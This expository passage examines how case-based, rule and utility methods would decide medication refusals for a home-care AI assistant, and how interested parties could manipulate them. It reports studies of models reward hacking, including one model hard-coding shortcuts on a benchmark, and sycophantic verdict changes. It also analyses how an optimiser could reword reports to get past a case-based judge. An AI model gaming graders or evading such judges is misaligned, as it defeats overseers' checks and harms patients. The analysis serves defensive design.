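The single number also doesn't show why people found a comparison difficult. If raters split evenly between two answers, the model gives both answers roughly equal rewards, whether the raters disagreed, guessed or thought the answers were on a par. A slight improvement to either answer can then give it the higher reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises utility representations for neglecting values that people may be unable to measure on one scale. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

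Some researchers have tried to build a full utility function from limited judgements. A Future of Life Institute podcast describes Stuart Armstrong's plan to identify people's partial preferences and combine them into an "adequate" utility function. The episode's topics include how human values can be contradictory and underdefined, so the method would have to resolve conflicts that people had not resolved themselves.

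Designers can learn utilities from cases, so what the machine optimises, and how hard, matters more than whether it uses cases or utilities. Once a situation has arisen, a nearest-case assistant looks for the verdict that best matches past ones. An assistant that maximises utility over outcomes also has an incentive to change the situation if that would raise its score. The number of options searched matters too. An assistant choosing between "notify" and "respect" has only two, whereas a language model in training can try a huge variety of answers and may find some that earn high rewards for the wrong reasons.

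A similarity score could cause the same trouble if a designer used it as a reward. An assistant rewarded for making new cases resemble C might learn to ask leading questions that raised patients' understanding scores. A designer can also limit what a learned utility function does. For example, the system could use the function only to choose between the two acts, and pass a case like X to a person when the probability is close to 50%.

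## Errors and manipulation, compared with rules and utilities

The assistant may decide on wrong information because a nurse misjudges how much harm a missed dose would do, or because someone who profits from a particular verdict describes the patient misleadingly. Some methods change their verdict more easily than others when the information is wrong, and we can measure the difference using the medication example.

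### How large an error changes the verdict on X

Case X has a harm score of 6 and an understanding score of 7. The table shows how far one score must move, with the other fixed, to change each method's verdict.

| Method | Verdict on X | Change in harm needed | Change in understanding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case | respect | up by more than 0.2 | down by more than 0.33 |
| Rule (notify if harm is 5 or more) | notify | down by more than 1 | no change is enough |
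| Score (harm minus understanding) | respect | up by more than 1 | down by more than 1 |
| Result model of precedent | open | no change is enough | no change is enough |

The first row follows from the boundary between C and D, 10*h* − 6*u* = 20. When understanding (*u*) is 7, the boundary is at a harm score (*h*) of 6.2.

Suppose nurses' harm scores are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one point. In about 42% of assessments, the nearest-case verdict on X would then differ from the one the true scores give. For the rule and the score, the figure is about 16%.

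These margins depend on X as well as on the methods. For a patient with a harm of 5 and an understanding of 9, the rule has no margin, because any drop in harm changes its verdict. The nearest-case verdict on the same patient holds until harm rises above 7.4. Any method that always picks one of two verdicts has a boundary between them, and small errors matter most for patients near it.

The result model has a wide band of open cases instead of a single boundary. X stays open unless both scores change. For example, harm would have to rise to 9 and understanding fall to 6 before D required the assistant to notify. Turning a required "notify" into a required "respect" would take errors totalling at least eight points. A smaller error can still send a patient's case to a reviewer unnecessarily, or let the assistant act alone when it should have asked.

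A mistake in a stored verdict is much more serious under the result model than under the nearest-case method. Suppose a clerk enters D as "respect" by mistake. Under the result model, the assistant must then respect every refusal with a harm of 9 or less and an understanding of 6 or more, including X's. The altered D doesn't conflict with A, B or C, so a consistency check wouldn't find the mistake. Under the nearest-case method, the same mistake affects only patients whose nearest case is D, and X isn't one of them.

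### How much language models' verdicts vary

If a language model describes the patient or gives the verdict, its answer can change even when the facts stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They gave several versions of each dispute to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models were rerun on the unchanged text. Retelling the dispute from another point of view altered 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, altered 22.8%.

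In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. These models are fairly old, but newer ones have related problems.

The form of a question can affect a model's moral judgment. A consistent judge who answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this by asking ten recent models 1.35 million questions about 20 dilemmas, using 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In all 23, irrelevant features such as the order of the options measurably affected the answers. On a scale where 0 means no bias and −1 means answering "no" to everything,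 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning turned off. A designer can avoid much of this by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having a second model record it. Recording models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode has a smaller effect. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios and found that reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of each model's verdicts, but most of the scenarios were easy. On the 21 where the models disagreed, agreement was close to chance, partly because Madur had selected them for disagreement. With reasoning on, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, so reasoning may help on hard cases.

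Pressure from a user can matter far more. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven recent models to judge 240 short moral stories, then asked again with and without a remark from the user. When the remark asserted the opposite verdict fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without the remark, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 25.5 points more often. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict more often. The effect was much larger for stories on which a model was already divided. On ten such stories, the remark made Sonnet 5 switch 91.7 points more often. A model that finds X difficult might therefore change its verdict simply because the patient's daughter disagrees with it.

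A model that never changes its answer isn't ideal either, since the daughter may be right. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine mostly older models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On moral questions, strong versions of this message made the models abandon 37.1% of their correct answers and correct 36.8% of their wrong ones. Before any pressure, however, the models matched the test's official answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. If they couldn't identify which answers the test counted as correct, pressure should change correct and wrong answers at about the same rate.

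### Steering the description and the search

Someone who wants a particular verdict can exploit this instability. Suppose a drug company wants the assistant to call a clinician whenever a patient refuses its tablets, because many patients give in after the call. The company could try to influence how people describe the patient, which settled cases the assistant retrieves, which new cases enter the case base, or the order in which cases are decided.

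Raising the harm score from 6 to 6.3 would be enough to change the nearest-case verdict on X, and giving nurses an alarming leaflet might achieve that. Persuading the designer to double the weight on understanding would also change the verdict, and would look like a concession to patients. Emotive wording may have an effect even if the facts are unchanged. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), which tests how models allocate medical care between two people, reports that moralised wording raised GPT-5-mini's rate of switching to the other person from 61% to 92% when the added detail was race.

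With yes-or-no factors, an interested party would instead look for a difference between the new case and an unwelcome precedent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that 26 factors allow 2²⁶ descriptions, or about 67 million, so a lawyer can easily find a distinguishing factor. It proposes applying precedents to one issue at a time. No issue in its example has more than five components, so 32 cases would be enough to settle any one issue, and fewer than 150 would settle the whole area.

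The search for precedents can also be manipulated. If it returns A and D but not B and C, the language model receives only precedents that favour notifying, even though every record is accurate. A company that supplies case reports could fill them with phrases patients often use, so that a keyword search ranks them highly.

Wrong verdicts in a case store can also affect new decisions. Yao and colleagues reversed every verdict in a store of 780 cases and used a keyword search to select three cases for each request. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the reversed verdicts, and 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. The researchers detected no such shift in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. In a separate test, warning DeepSeek that the database might contain wrong decisions reduced the influence of the recorded verdicts by less than half.

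### Planting a case

Suppose the company gets one plausible-looking new case accepted, with a harm of 6, an understanding of 6 and the verdict "notify". Its squared distance from X is 1, compared with 8 for C, so the nearest-case verdict on X changes to "notify".

Using all the cases doesn't prevent this. In the exemplar model, the probability of "respect" for X falls from 0.62 to 0.15. The prototype model's verdict also changes, because the "notify" average moves to about (7.7, 4.7), which is closer to X (squared distance 8.2) than the "respect" average is (11.25).

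Under the result model, the planted case requires "notify" only when harm is at least 6 and understanding is at most 6. The patient in X scores 7 for understanding, so X stays undecided. But a company that knew how the model worked would plant a different case, with harm 5, understanding 8 and the verdict "notify". X involves more harm and less understanding than that, so the assistant would have to notify. This case doesn't conflict with A to D either, but reviewers are more likely to question it because it overrides a patient who understands her decision well and faces only moderate harm.

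Adding a case changes a utility function learned from cases, but not a rule or utility function that a designer has already fixed. Suppose a designer sets the weight on understanding to about 0.97, the middle of the range that fits the original four cases. The verdict in X is then to respect the refusal. The planted case at (6, 6) requires a weight below 1, which moves the middle of the range to about 0.72 and changes the verdict to "notify".

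A planted case is also hard to override by adding correct ones. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) models lower courts that infer the right decision from the nearest precedents, in an area of law where similar facts usually but not always deserve similar outcomes. A new decision between two precedents with the same verdict usually changes nothing. If it reaches the opposite verdict, it creates an exception that also covers similar cases, and later decisions can shrink this exception but never remove it. Reviewers using the nearest-case method can likewise surround the planted case with correct ones, but an identical patient will still get the planted verdict until someone deletes the case.

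### Choosing the order of cases

If the assistant stores its own verdicts as settled cases, a company can influence it without falsifying anything, just by changing the order in which cases arrive. For example, a second new patient, Y, might have a harm of 7 and an understanding of 7. If Y refuses before X does, the nearest settled case to Y is D, so the assistant notifies. Y is then the nearest case to X, so the assistant notifies again. If X refuses first, the nearest case to X is C, so the assistant respects the refusal. X is then the nearest case to Y, so the assistant respects Y's refusal too.

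Under the result model, X and Y are both open, so a reviewer decides them. The order matters because choosing "notify" for X would require the same verdict for Y, but a reviewer who first chose "notify" for Y would still be free to respect the refusal in X.

Lawyers who want to change the law plan such sequences deliberately. Baker and Biglaiser (2014), in *A Model of Cause Lawyering*, give an example in which a court grants a small request half the time, but a request for twice as much only one time in eight. Two small requests in a row therefore both succeed one time in four, twice as often as a single request for everything. The disadvantage is that the lawyer is less likely to end up with a compromise. In their model, the most committed advocates accept this and make the smallest requests.

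Their historical example is the campaign by the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, against segregated schools. Its lawyers began by seeking equal pay for black teachers, which didn't challenge segregation itself. They then challenged Missouri for providing no law school for black students, and later argued that a separate law school in Texas could never be equal. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Small steps can correct an injustice as well as lead to laxism, so a system that blocked every gradual change to prevent laxism would also prevent corrections like this one.

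The side that plans ahead usually has a stake in more than one case. A drug company, for example, cares about thousands of future refusals, while a patient may care only about her own. Fon, Parisi and Depoorter (2002), in *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change*, found that when courts follow earlier decisions, unequal stakes can cause legal rules to consolidate or contract.

### Bad teachers and fixed moral principles

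An attacker with enough access could corrupt all the training material instead of adding one case. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested this on a program that learns norms from what people tell it. They trained it in an "Inverted World", where every lesson was reversed, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers were both obligatory. They then asked it about 34 moral norms and 75 conventions.

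The basic program got all 34 moral questions wrong. A second version had five fixed principles, or axioms. Four prohibited harm, unfairness, restricting freedom and blocking access to resources, and the fifth required helping others. This version checked each action against the axioms before adopting what people had taught it. For example, its background knowledge implied that kicking a dog harms it, so no amount of teaching could make the program classify kicking dogs as acceptable.

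With the axioms, the program got 28 of the 34 moral questions right. It also adopted 74 of the 75 reversed conventions, as the researchers wanted, since a society can reasonably choose its own table manners. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which the program classed as harm.

The axioms gave correct results for all 27 prohibitions but only 1 of the 7 obligations. If harming people is wrong, every way of harming them is wrong. But a general duty to help doesn't make every way of helping a duty, so the program couldn't infer from it that people should help someone who is injured.

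The test was somewhat favourable to the axioms. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a norm was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles, and they added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. The axioms also wouldn't settle case X, where notifying may restrict the patient's freedom and not notifying may allow harm. A designer could still use the idea to protect clear cases. For example, a fixed rule to notify whenever harm is at least 8 and understanding is at most 2 would preserve the verdict in case A, whatever anyone added to the case base.

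### How rules and utilities go wrong

Fixed rules can also go wrong, for example by giving too much weight to a tiny difference. Under the rule "notify if harm is 5 or more", the assistant calls a clinician about a patient with a harm score of 5 who understands everything, but not about one with a score of 4.9 who understands nothing. The nearest-case method would notify a clinician about the second patient, because that patient most resembles A.

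Rules also have loopholes. If the assistant scores each medicine separately, a patient could refuse three medicines with a harm score of 4 each, and the assistant would never call anyone. A rule about refusals, if read too literally, also wouldn't apply to a patient who says "not now" at every dose, because she has never actually refused.

With a utility function, the main danger is that maximising the score magnifies its errors. Suppose an assistant chooses among equally good responses, and its estimate of each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the response with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error in its favour. With two responses, the assistant overestimates its choice by about 0.56 on average. This rises to about 2.5 with 100 responses and 3.9 with 10,000. A capable system can do even more damage by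 deliberately looking for errors.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports attempts to game its grading in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Of the fourteen models tested, Argon had the highest rate, 5.3%. In one attempt, on a task involving MicroPython, a small version of the Python programming language, Argon hard-coded shortcuts for the public functions, but the shortcuts failed the hidden checks.

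*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) is less reassuring. Nearly every model it tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The two results are compatible, because a model can cheat rarely overall and still cheat when a task is hard enough. Training may also make cheating more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, a version with further reward-based training, did so 13.9% of the time.

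### Whether an optimiser can get past a case-based judge

Suppose a designer builds a judge that uses settled cases to approve or reject another AI system's proposals, and that system searches for proposals the judge will approve. Using cases arguably makes this search less dangerous than using a utility score. A utility score may keep rising as an act becomes more extreme, but similarity to a settled case is highest when the new case matches the old one, so going beyond that match gains nothing. The result model is stricter, because it requires approval only for an act with at least as much support as one that reviewers have already approved.

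But the judge sees only a description, and the other system may be able to produce thousands of them. For a patient with a harm of 8 and an understanding of 7, the nearest-case verdict is "notify". To avoid calling a clinician, the other system needs a description with a harm score below 6.2. If rewording the report changes the score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.6, each attempt has about a 1 in 740 chance of success. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is about 74%.

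Random rewording would almost never work against the result model, because harm would have to fall by at least four points and understanding rise too. But the system could still exploit whatever the record leaves out. If it talked a patient into refusing her tablets, and the record had no entry for pressure, her refusal could look exactly like C.

Optimisation can make a model's moral verdicts more consistent without improving its moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write arguments that the same model, acting as judge, rated highly. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts after training, down from 14.3%. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%) and correctly identified the moral of a fable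 less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%).

When the original model was given four worked examples instead of being trained, reversing the options changed only 2.1% of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. This suggests that examples can make a model more consistent without making it harder to mislead, although the experiment didn't test similarity to settled cases.

A system that has learned to game one grader may also adapt to another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that training models to exploit rewards made their behaviour shift further towards whatever they believed the grader preferred. A case-based judge is therefore probably safer than an open-ended utility score only if someone other than the optimiser describes the proposals and the judge can decline to decide.

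### Defences and their costs

One defence is to have several people describe each patient independently. Given the nurses' errors described earlier, averaging three harm scores reduces the chance of a wrong nearest-case verdict on X only from 42% to about 36%. Getting that chance below 5% would take 68 nurses, compared with three for the rule or the score. For patients as close to the boundary as X, asking a reviewer to decide would take less work.

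Having several describers helps more against deliberate distortion. If two nurses score the harm at 6 and the company's adviser scores it at 10, the average is 7.3 but the median is 6. This protection fails if the company influences a second describer. It also fails if everyone relies on the same leaflet or language model, because their errors are then not independent.

Requiring reasons makes a suspicious verdict easier to challenge. Someone who wants to plant the case at (6, 6) would have to explain why the clinician should be called, and a reviewer could check whether that explanation fits other cases. But the reasons must be hard to rewrite, or they stop constraining later decisions, as in the argument that the reason model collapses.

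Written reasons give language models less protection. When Huang and Zhang attached a model's own reasons to its earlier verdict, the effect of the user's confident disagreement fell by only 3.1 points on average. Text of the same length that described the verdict as carefully considered but contained no argument produced much of the same reduction.

Publishing the case base would let patients' groups look for planted cases and check whether the assistant treats similar patients alike. It would also help anyone trying to manipulate the assistant. A company that has cases A to D and the distance formula can calculate that the verdict on X changes at a harm of 6.2. The designer could keep some cases secret for testing, like the hidden checks that caught Argon's shortcuts, but patients couldn't challenge those cases. The designer would also have to remove any private medical details from real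 cases, and some of those details may explain the verdict.

Reviewers can also test a new precedent before accepting it by running the assistant on a set of sample patients with and without the new case. This would show them that the planted case at (6, 6) changes the verdict on X. They need ways to undo mistakes as well, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalises two that courts use. A court with enough authority can overrule a decision, and a decision that disregarded a binding precedent may lose its own force. Both methods require the case base to record who decided each case, when, and with what authority.

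Reviewers can't examine every case. In Callander and Clark's model, a higher court choosing which case to review from those that fall between two existing precedents should usually pick one somewhere between the closest call and the case furthest from both precedents, because its decision will guide many similar cases. Review takes time, delays the correction of honest mistakes, and gives interested parties a reason to put pressure on the reviewers. Reviewers who rejected every case that changed many later verdicts would stop the drug company, but they would also have stopped the law school cases that led to *Brown*.

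## Situations the settled cases do not cover

Even if reviewers check every settled case, the home-care assistant may be unprepared for most of the patients it will meet. Sometimes no settled case is close. For example, a confused patient who refuses a vitamin tablet might score 1 for harm and 0 for understanding. The nearest settled case, A, the refusal of a heart drug, is 7.3 units away.

Sometimes the close cases support different decisions, as C and D do for X. A new situation can also have a relevant feature that nobody recorded. Suppose a lucid patient refuses an antibiotic for an infection that she could pass to her grandchildren. If the harm score counts only harm to her, she may score 2 for harm and 8 for understanding, exactly like B. The assistant would then respect her refusal without considering the risk to her grandchildren.

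### How much four cases cover

Each pair of scores for harm and understanding is a point in a 10-by-10 square, which has an area of 100 units. The result model extends a settled case's verdict only to cases that support it at least as strongly. Under this model, A requires "notify" in 4 units and D in 6, with an overlap of 2, so together they cover 8. B and C each require "respect" in 4 units, also with an overlap of 2, so together they cover 6. The model requires neither verdict in the remaining 86 units.

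| Method | Notify | Respect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | 8 | 6 | 86 |
| Nearest case, if within 2 units | 23 | 19 | 59 |
| Score, if every weight that fits A to D agrees | 33 | 22 | 44 |
| Nearest case, at any distance | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Rule (notify if harm is 5 or more) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Score (harm minus understanding) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

(Rounding means that some rows don't add up to exactly 100.)

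The two-unit limit and the set of weights each get their extra coverage from an added assumption. The limit assumes that patients within two units of each other deserve the same verdict, and the weights assume that a point of understanding is always worth the same amount of harm. The table treats every point in the square as equally likely, so it understates how many patients the four cases cover if most refusals resemble B.

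### Why recording more features thins coverage

Recording harm to other people as a third score is the obvious way to deal with the antibiotic, but each added feature is another on which a later case can be weaker than a precedent. If a precedent sits at the midpoint of every scale, half of each scale is at least as strong for its verdict, so with *n* features it covers (1/2)ⁿ of the space of possible cases. That is 25% with two features, 3.1% with five and 0.1% with ten.

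With ten features, one precedent can cover 25% of the space only if about 87% of each scale is at least as strong as the precedent's value. The reviewers would need to have notified a clinician when the harm was only 1.3 out of 10 and every other feature favoured notifying just as weakly. Distance limits cover even less. A radius of 2 around a single central case covers 12.6% of the space with two features, 0.17% with five and about 0.00003% with ten.

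In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom (2025) calls a case base complete if it requires a verdict in every possible situation. For some sets of features, no finite case base can be complete. Van Woerkom's example is judging whether offenders are likely to reoffend, where greater age counts towards low risk and more past offences count towards high risk. Any finite case base leaves undecided the case of someone who is older than everyone judged high-risk and has more past offences than everyone judged low-risk.

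The medication scores stop at 10, so settled cases could cover every combination of scores. If scores are whole numbers, two cases are enough to reproduce the rule about harm: "notify" at a harm of 5 and an understanding of 10, and "respect" at a harm of 4 and an understanding of 0. Reproducing the score of harm minus understanding takes 21 cases, all of them close calls, so paradigm cases would help little.

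Van Woerkom describes a procedure in which a program repeatedly finds an uncovered situation and adds it to the case base with its correct verdict. For a simplified, fictional welfare benefit, this produced a complete case base in which 19 cases were enough to decide every situation. The verdicts in that example came from a known rule, but for refusals of medicine people would have to supply them, and the program would repeatedly present them with the hardest cases.

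### Coverage on real decisions

The best measurement of how often past cases settle new ones uses decisions by the Dutch office that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken took about 30,600 of these decisions and kept a quarter for testing. Under the result model, only one verdict was possible in 2,926 of the 7,630 test cases, or 38%.

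That is surprisingly high for a system with 123 usable features. The likely reason is that the doctors leave a field empty when the applicant doesn't have the health problem it describes, so most applicants match on most features.

The required verdicts matched the experts' decisions 93.7% of the time. The table shows the results of the different ways the researchers handled the remaining 4,704 cases. The referral row is calculated from their figures and counts the experts as correct by definition.

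| When the result model requires no single verdict | Unfit drivers passed | Fit drivers failed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the driver | 52 | 2,702 | 63.9% |
| Pass the driver | 2,186 | 132 | 69.6% |
| Follow the nearest case | 360 | 309 | 91.2% |
| Refer the driver to an expert | 52 | 132 | 97.6% |

Using the nearest case alone scored 91.8%, slightly better than combining it with the result model. So a precedent that strictly applies isn't always a better guide than a similar case. One reason is that past decisions often conflicted, and only 54.5% of the cases the result model could use were consistent with the rest.

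In nearly half of the cases in the same data (14,741), a doctor had written an observation that didn't fit the predefined fields. The result model couldn't use these cases, and the nearest-case method counted any two different observations as equally unlike.

Conflicts between cases can also reveal a missing feature. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, and its developers say it uses regression models. Van Woerkom proved that scores from a broad class of such models never conflict under a fortiori reasoning, provided the records include every input. Yet in the public records, every raw COMPAS risk score conflicted with at least one other. Van Woerkom thinks this is most likely because the records lack some of the program's inputs, such as a score for drug problems. A designer who finds two patients with the same scores and opposite verdicts should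 likewise ask what the reviewers noticed that is missing from the record.

Disagreement among settled cases can be a bigger problem than their distance from a new one. In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, Peters, Bex and Prakken tested a looser method in which a case's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. In data on whether offenders reoffended, the better of their two versions could justify exactly one answer for 14% of people and both answers for the other 86%. When it could justify only one, that answer was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a standard machine-learning method on the same people. With the more common answer as the default for everyone else, its overall accuracy was 67%, compared with 66% for always giving the more common answer.

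### How rules and utilities fill the gaps

Rules have gaps too. Hart used the term "open texture" for doubts about what a rule's general words cover, such as whether "no vehicles in the park" applies to a tricycle. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argued that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want when an unforeseen one arises.

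Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, discusses a counterexample from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which local people want to set up a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller concluded that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

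*H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart's main point was about policy, not language. On this reading, he was recommending that people apply rules in a way that leaves judges some discretion. A designer can likewise leave a rule vague so that a person has to look at the doubtful cases.

In the medication example, "notify if harm is 5 or more" covers the whole square, but only after someone has decided what counts as harm and what counts as a refusal. A patient who takes half a tablet may or may not have refused it. Rule-based systems often close such gaps with a default, such as "what is not forbidden is allowed". If half a tablet isn't a refusal, no rule requires a call, so the assistant does nothing. This default is simple and predictable, but it permits anything the rule-writer overlooked.

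A utility function returns a score for whatever inputs it is given, even if those inputs make no sense. Suppose a patient is asleep when her tablet is due, and the assistant records her understanding as 0 and the harm as 3. The score is 3 − 0 = 3, so the assistant calls a clinician about a refusal that never happened. Nothing about the score distinguishes her from the patients the designer had in mind.

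### Who decides an uncovered case

A designer can set a distance threshold, so that the assistant acts only when a settled case is close enough. With a limit of 2 units, it would make no decision about X, whose nearest case is 2.83 units away. With a limit of 3, it would find C but not D, which is 3.16 units away, and would respect the refusal without considering that D was decided differently. So it also needs to check that the nearest opposing case is further away by some minimum margin. For X the difference is only 0.33. These two limits give the designer power, because they determine which patients get a person's attention. Both are hard to justify, and neither would catch the patient with the antibiotic.

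Referral gives the decision to people, which takes their time. If ten thousand homes each had one refusal a week, and the refusals were spread evenly over the square, the result model would leave 8,600 a week for review. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 36 people. The workload should fall as the reviewers' answers become precedents. Respecting the refusal in X would raise coverage from 14 units to 26, and notifying would raise it to 34. But whoever happens to review X would then also be deciding for many later patients.

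A national police force uses a simplified version of such a system to identify dishonest web shops. *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) explains how the system can save an analyst work when some facts are unknown. The program checks whether the verdict would be the same however the unknown facts turned out. If not, it lists the facts worth investigating. In the paper's example, a shop has six complaints and no trustmark, and nobody knows whether its payment option is fake or whether it has a page of terms and conditions. If the payment option is fake, the precedents require a verdict against the shop with or without the page, so the analyst tests the payment option by trying to pay.

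The assistant could do the same. If harm is 9 and understanding is between 0 and 5, D requires it to notify, so it needn't question the patient further. It shouldn't treat a blank as a "no", though. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a verdict the precedents seem to require may no longer be required once an unknown factor is filled in. This approach helps when a field is blank, but not when the record has no field for the relevant fact.

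Referral also needs a default, because the assistant has to do something while the patient waits. Peters and colleagues suggest choosing the answer with the more acceptable worst case, or following a professional or legal principle such as the presumption of innocence. As the driving figures show, a default that looks cautious can shift the errors onto other people. Failing every doubtful driver kept nearly all the unfit ones off the road but also failed 2,702 fit ones. Notifying about X protects her health but gives little weight to her right to decide. The person who sets the default chooses which of these matters more, usually without meeting any of the patients.

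A general principle can handle the uncovered situations more thoughtfully than a blanket default. The assistant could follow the settled cases where the result model requires a verdict, and otherwise notify only if harm exceeds understanding. But the principle would then determine the verdict for 86 of the 100 units, giving whoever wrote it far more influence than the reviewers. People would call the assistant case-based even though it mostly followed a formula.

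### Why bad verdicts last

Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that adding cases under the result model never removes a verdict that an old case already requires, so it can't correct a bad one.

Suppose a designer builds the case base from old hospital decisions, made when doctors thought people with a psychiatric diagnosis shouldn't refuse medicine. In the record, the diagnosis counts as a factor in favour of notifying. In one case, a patient with a diagnosis had a harm of 3 and an understanding of 9, and the verdict was "notify". The assistant must therefore notify about every patient with a diagnosis whose harm is at least 3 and whose understanding is at most 9. That covers 63 of the 100 units for these patients. Present-day reviewers can't correct this prejudice by adding fairer verdicts in that area, because each would contradict the old one and the method doesn't allow inconsistency.

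Reviewers can at least find such cases without reading everything. Van Woerkom calls a case a landmark if no other case requires its verdict, and shows that the landmarks alone produce all the required verdicts. A set of 5,873 records on whether offenders reoffended contained only 88 landmarks. The most influential were outliers, such as a 23-year-old man with eleven earlier offences who didn't reoffend. But removing a landmark can turn cases it had made redundant into landmarks, so reviewers have to look again after each removal.

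### Overruling

When an analyst's new verdict conflicts with old ones, Odekerken and colleagues let the analyst choose whether to leave the new verdict out of the case base, delete the conflicting old cases, correct the descriptions of those cases, or correct the description of the new one. An analyst who decides new cases can therefore also delete or change old ones.

Courts divide the power to overrule by rank. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* uses a version of the courts of England and Wales in which the Supreme Court can overrule any court, including itself. The Court of Appeal can overrule the High Court but must follow its own past decisions, and county court decisions bind no court. A clinic could similarly let a national board overrule local reviewers but not the reverse.

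A decision that ignored a binding precedent is harder to handle. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) points out that the ignored precedent may itself have ignored an earlier one, so a program has to trace each chain of precedents back before it can determine which decisions count.

The assistant also needs a record of which later verdicts relied on the overruled one. Suppose it has stored "notify" for patient Y (7, 7) because D was the nearest case. If reviewers then overrule D, Y is still the nearest case to X, so the assistant notifies about X because of a verdict the reviewers have rejected. Recording that Y depended on D would let reviewers find Y's verdict.

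### How far a correction spreads

Suppose reviewers decide that the verdict in D should have been "respect". The effect depends on the method.

| Method | Change made | Effect on the 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Result model | D becomes "respect" | 4 go from "notify" to open, 30 from open to "respect" |
| Nearest case | D becomes "respect" | 21 go from "notify" to "respect" |
| Rule | add "unless understanding is 6 or more" | 20 go from "notify" to "respect" |
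| Score | raise the weight on understanding from 1 to 1.5, the lowest that fits | 17 go from "notify" to "respect" |

Under the nearest-case method, only patients whose nearest case is D get a different verdict. Refitting the score changes the fewest units, but some of those are far from D. A patient with harm 3 and understanding 2 used to score 1, so the assistant notified. With the new weight she scores 0 and the assistant respects her refusal, although she has little in common with the patient in D and understands far less.

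The edit to the rule is the easiest to read before it takes effect, because anyone can see that it applies whenever understanding is 6 or more. But the designer had to choose the wording. "Unless harm is 9 or more and understanding is 6 or more" would also have corrected D and changed only 4 units instead of 20.
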